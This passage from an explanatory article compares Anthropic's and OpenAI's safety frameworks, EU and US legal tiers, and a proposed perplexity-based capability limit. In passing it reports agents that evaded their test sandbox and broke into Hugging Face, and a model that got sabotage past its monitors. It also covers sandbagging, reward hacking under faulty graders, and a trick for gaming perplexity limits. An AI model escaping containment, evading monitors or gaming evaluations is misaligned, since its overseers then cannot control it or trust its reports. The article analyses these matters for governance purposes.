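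Under the new wording, the test is whether a model can replace such an expert. This requires greater ability from the model but sets a lower threshold for harm, because weapons as damaging as COVID-19 now count. The change had little effect on the public release of Fable 5 because Anthropic extended its protections anyway.

The automated research threshold was harder to define. The April wording did not resolve one case, in which AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down. Anthropic addressed that case in July.

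Suppose a normal year used to bring a ninefold advance and would now bring only a threefold one without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, because a ninefold advance is two threefold advances in a row. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and here the overall pace has not risen and may continue as before.

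That reasoning holds only while the slowdown lasts. If the other causes of progress recovered, for example because more computing power became available, the full effect of AI would appear quickly. Anthropic would then have less warning than if it had counted AI's contribution from the start.

### Learning from experience or moving the line

Anthropic presents these revisions as lessons learned. A less charitable reading is that the company changes a rule when one of its models is about to break it, and several dates are consistent with this. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. It removed the entry-level research threshold two weeks after struggling to rule out that a model had reached it, and it reworded CB-2 two weeks before releasing Mythos 5.

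We would expect these dates under either reading, however, because people often discover that a definition is vague only when they have to apply it to a real case. The changes themselves are more informative. The new misalignment threshold includes older models and CB-2 now covers less destructive weapons, so Anthropic did not simply raise every threshold. The clearer trend is that crossing a future threshold commits the company to less than before.

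Williams and Freund worry most about Anthropic ending its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to release a model whose risks are too high. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments because it would have been costly, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

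Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. Its first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second allowed it to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the risk reports and note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

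They report another argument for the change, which concerns the reliability of ratings. If a company must pause or buy very expensive security when a model crosses a threshold, its staff have a reason to find that no model has crossed it. Lighter consequences should lead staff to rate models more honestly. Anthropic's decision in August to raise its misalignment rating fits this argument, because the higher rating did not oblige the company to stop anything. But a threshold that has no consequences for the company protects nobody unless outsiders react when it is crossed.

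Anthropic could make its revisions easier to judge by rating the next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both ratings. Readers could then see whether the new wording changed the outcome. Anthropic's comment on the literal meaning of CB-2 came close to this, but readers had it only because the company chose to provide it.

### What OpenAI's categories leave out

OpenAI made its largest revision in April 2025, when it dropped its Low and Medium levels. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), each remaining level corresponds to "specific operational commitments".

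The revision also removed persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI now deals with it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work better than a test before release, since an influence campaign is easier to recognise once someone is running it. But a finding about a model's persuasive ability can no longer trigger the framework's rule against release.

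OpenAI calls a third group of dangers Research Categories. They include long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards. The company studies them but has no High or Critical level for them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked around the barriers of their test environment for days, behavior closest to autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI's framework could rate those agents for their hacking skill, but it had no level at which their tendency to get past controls would have required stronger containment.

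Like Anthropic, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly admit the adjustment. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

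OpenAI now faces the same suspicion as Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. If the new version defines Critical differently, outsiders will want to know whether Astra would meet the new definition.

### Rules that apply before a rating

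A rule based on categories can't protect a company before it has determined a model's category. OpenAI has begun to fill this gap with rules that apply to every frontier model at a given stage of its life. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but the company called that standard an aspiration.

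OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes with no live internet access. Once staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. At release, the company adds protections against public misuse. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. Under this scheme, an unrated research model should be strongly contained from the start, unlike the models that attacked Hugging Face.

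OpenAI also has a faster way to stop a model. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system is designed to stop the models if it fails, rather than let them continue unwatched.

The 35-second shutdown begins only when someone decides to act, so under the alert timetable that OpenAI set in August, a doubtful case could still take about an hour. In the clearest kind of case, where monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

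An automatic rule works well for internet access because a computer can detect it without human interpretation. No comparable signal exists for giving a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a biological weapon. For such dangers, the new reviews will depend on the same uncertain evidence as the ratings.

### Legal categories and their duties

Legislators need categories that a company can't easily argue its way out of. Many have based them on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training and which doesn't depend on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities.

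| Law | Who falls under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
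| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The European figure only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model doesn't have the most advanced capabilities, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. California's definition has no such flexibility, and better training methods can make it out of date. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If California counts operations in the same way, some of the world's most capable models are not legally "frontier models" there, so the duties that apply to each frontier model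 don't cover them.

#### Risk tiers under the European code

The amount of computation used to train a model determines whether the European duties apply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. To assess that, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for developers to define risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The companies write the tiers themselves, so their own ratings are also used in a legal setting.

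OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties in Europe and California, has three tiers. For both cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely resembles High. OpenAI does not formally equate the two scales, but a model with Astra's cybersecurity rating would be hard to place below Tier 3.

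The legal document also covers things that OpenAI's own framework leaves out. It restores a category for weak models, as Tier 1, and restores harmful manipulation as a risk the company must address, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for it. Its loss-of-control section sets Tier 2 for models that can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read their reasoning. OpenAI's finding that Astra could sometimes get sabotage past its monitors when told to would be relevant evidence, although the tier requires a model to evade detection reliably.

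The legal framework also sets a far lower threshold for harm. It covers a model that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, rather than thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Anthropic uses similar figures in its separate compliance framework. A cyberattack could cause a billion dollars of damage without destabilising the world, so legal rules may cover dangers like those of Mythos Preview even though Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for them.

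A higher tier does not by itself prevent a release. At every tier, OpenAI may release a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must record its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. For models covered by European law, it must also update its report if something seriously undermines those reasons, and consider updating the report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip that update if the model hasn't materially changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. These exceptions save work but let an old assessment stand for longer.

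#### What the laws enforce

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so companies have a reason to be careful about what they put in them. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal frameworks separate from their main safety policies, and some of their most demanding promises, such as OpenAI's commitment to halt development of an unprotected Critical model, come from the main policies. California also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but proving that a company misled people about a voluntary commitment is harder than proving that it broke a rule in its legal framework.

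The definition of an incident limits what the laws cover in a similar way. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model files, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. An agent that quietly breaks into another company's servers may not fit any of these descriptions, so a serious warning sign could go unreported because nobody was hurt.

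### A limit based on text prediction

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a category that all leading developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligent systems, which far exceed human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

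OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind careless ones, which is similar to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost".

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported the idea a week earlier, when Jakub Pachocki put it forward. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, before seeing it. If it gives the N words that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

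perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity has advantages over the tests behind current ratings. It takes little compute to measure, it doesn't saturate the way a quiz does, and a model's refusal to answer can't distort it. If developers used the same text and counted words the same way, they could compare their models directly.

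Perplexity measures general ability and contains no threat model, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in hacking skill if one had been trained in hacking. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity doesn't measure that either. Somebody would have to find the score at which monitoring begins to fail, and that score might differ between companies' models. Constantin adds that the proposal gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules.

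Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could make its model appear much weaker by averaging the model's predictions with those of a program that spreads probability thinly over every possible word. Each probability in the example would fall by about half, to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the perplexity would double to 8. The word the model ranks as most likely would be the same every time, so the model would be just as capable. An inspector with access to the model could detect this, but the proposal doesn't yet provide for one.

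Kaplan also objects that, even if nobody cheated, a limit on perplexity would encourage companies to make their models more capable through reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's performance on tasks without making it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning can also reward an agent for breaking rules if the grader is faulty. A strict limit could therefore push developers towards models that score as less intelligent but are harder to trust. Perplexity would be safer as an alert threshold. A company whose model reached a new low score would have to test it for specific dangers, and no company could skip testing because its model scored high.
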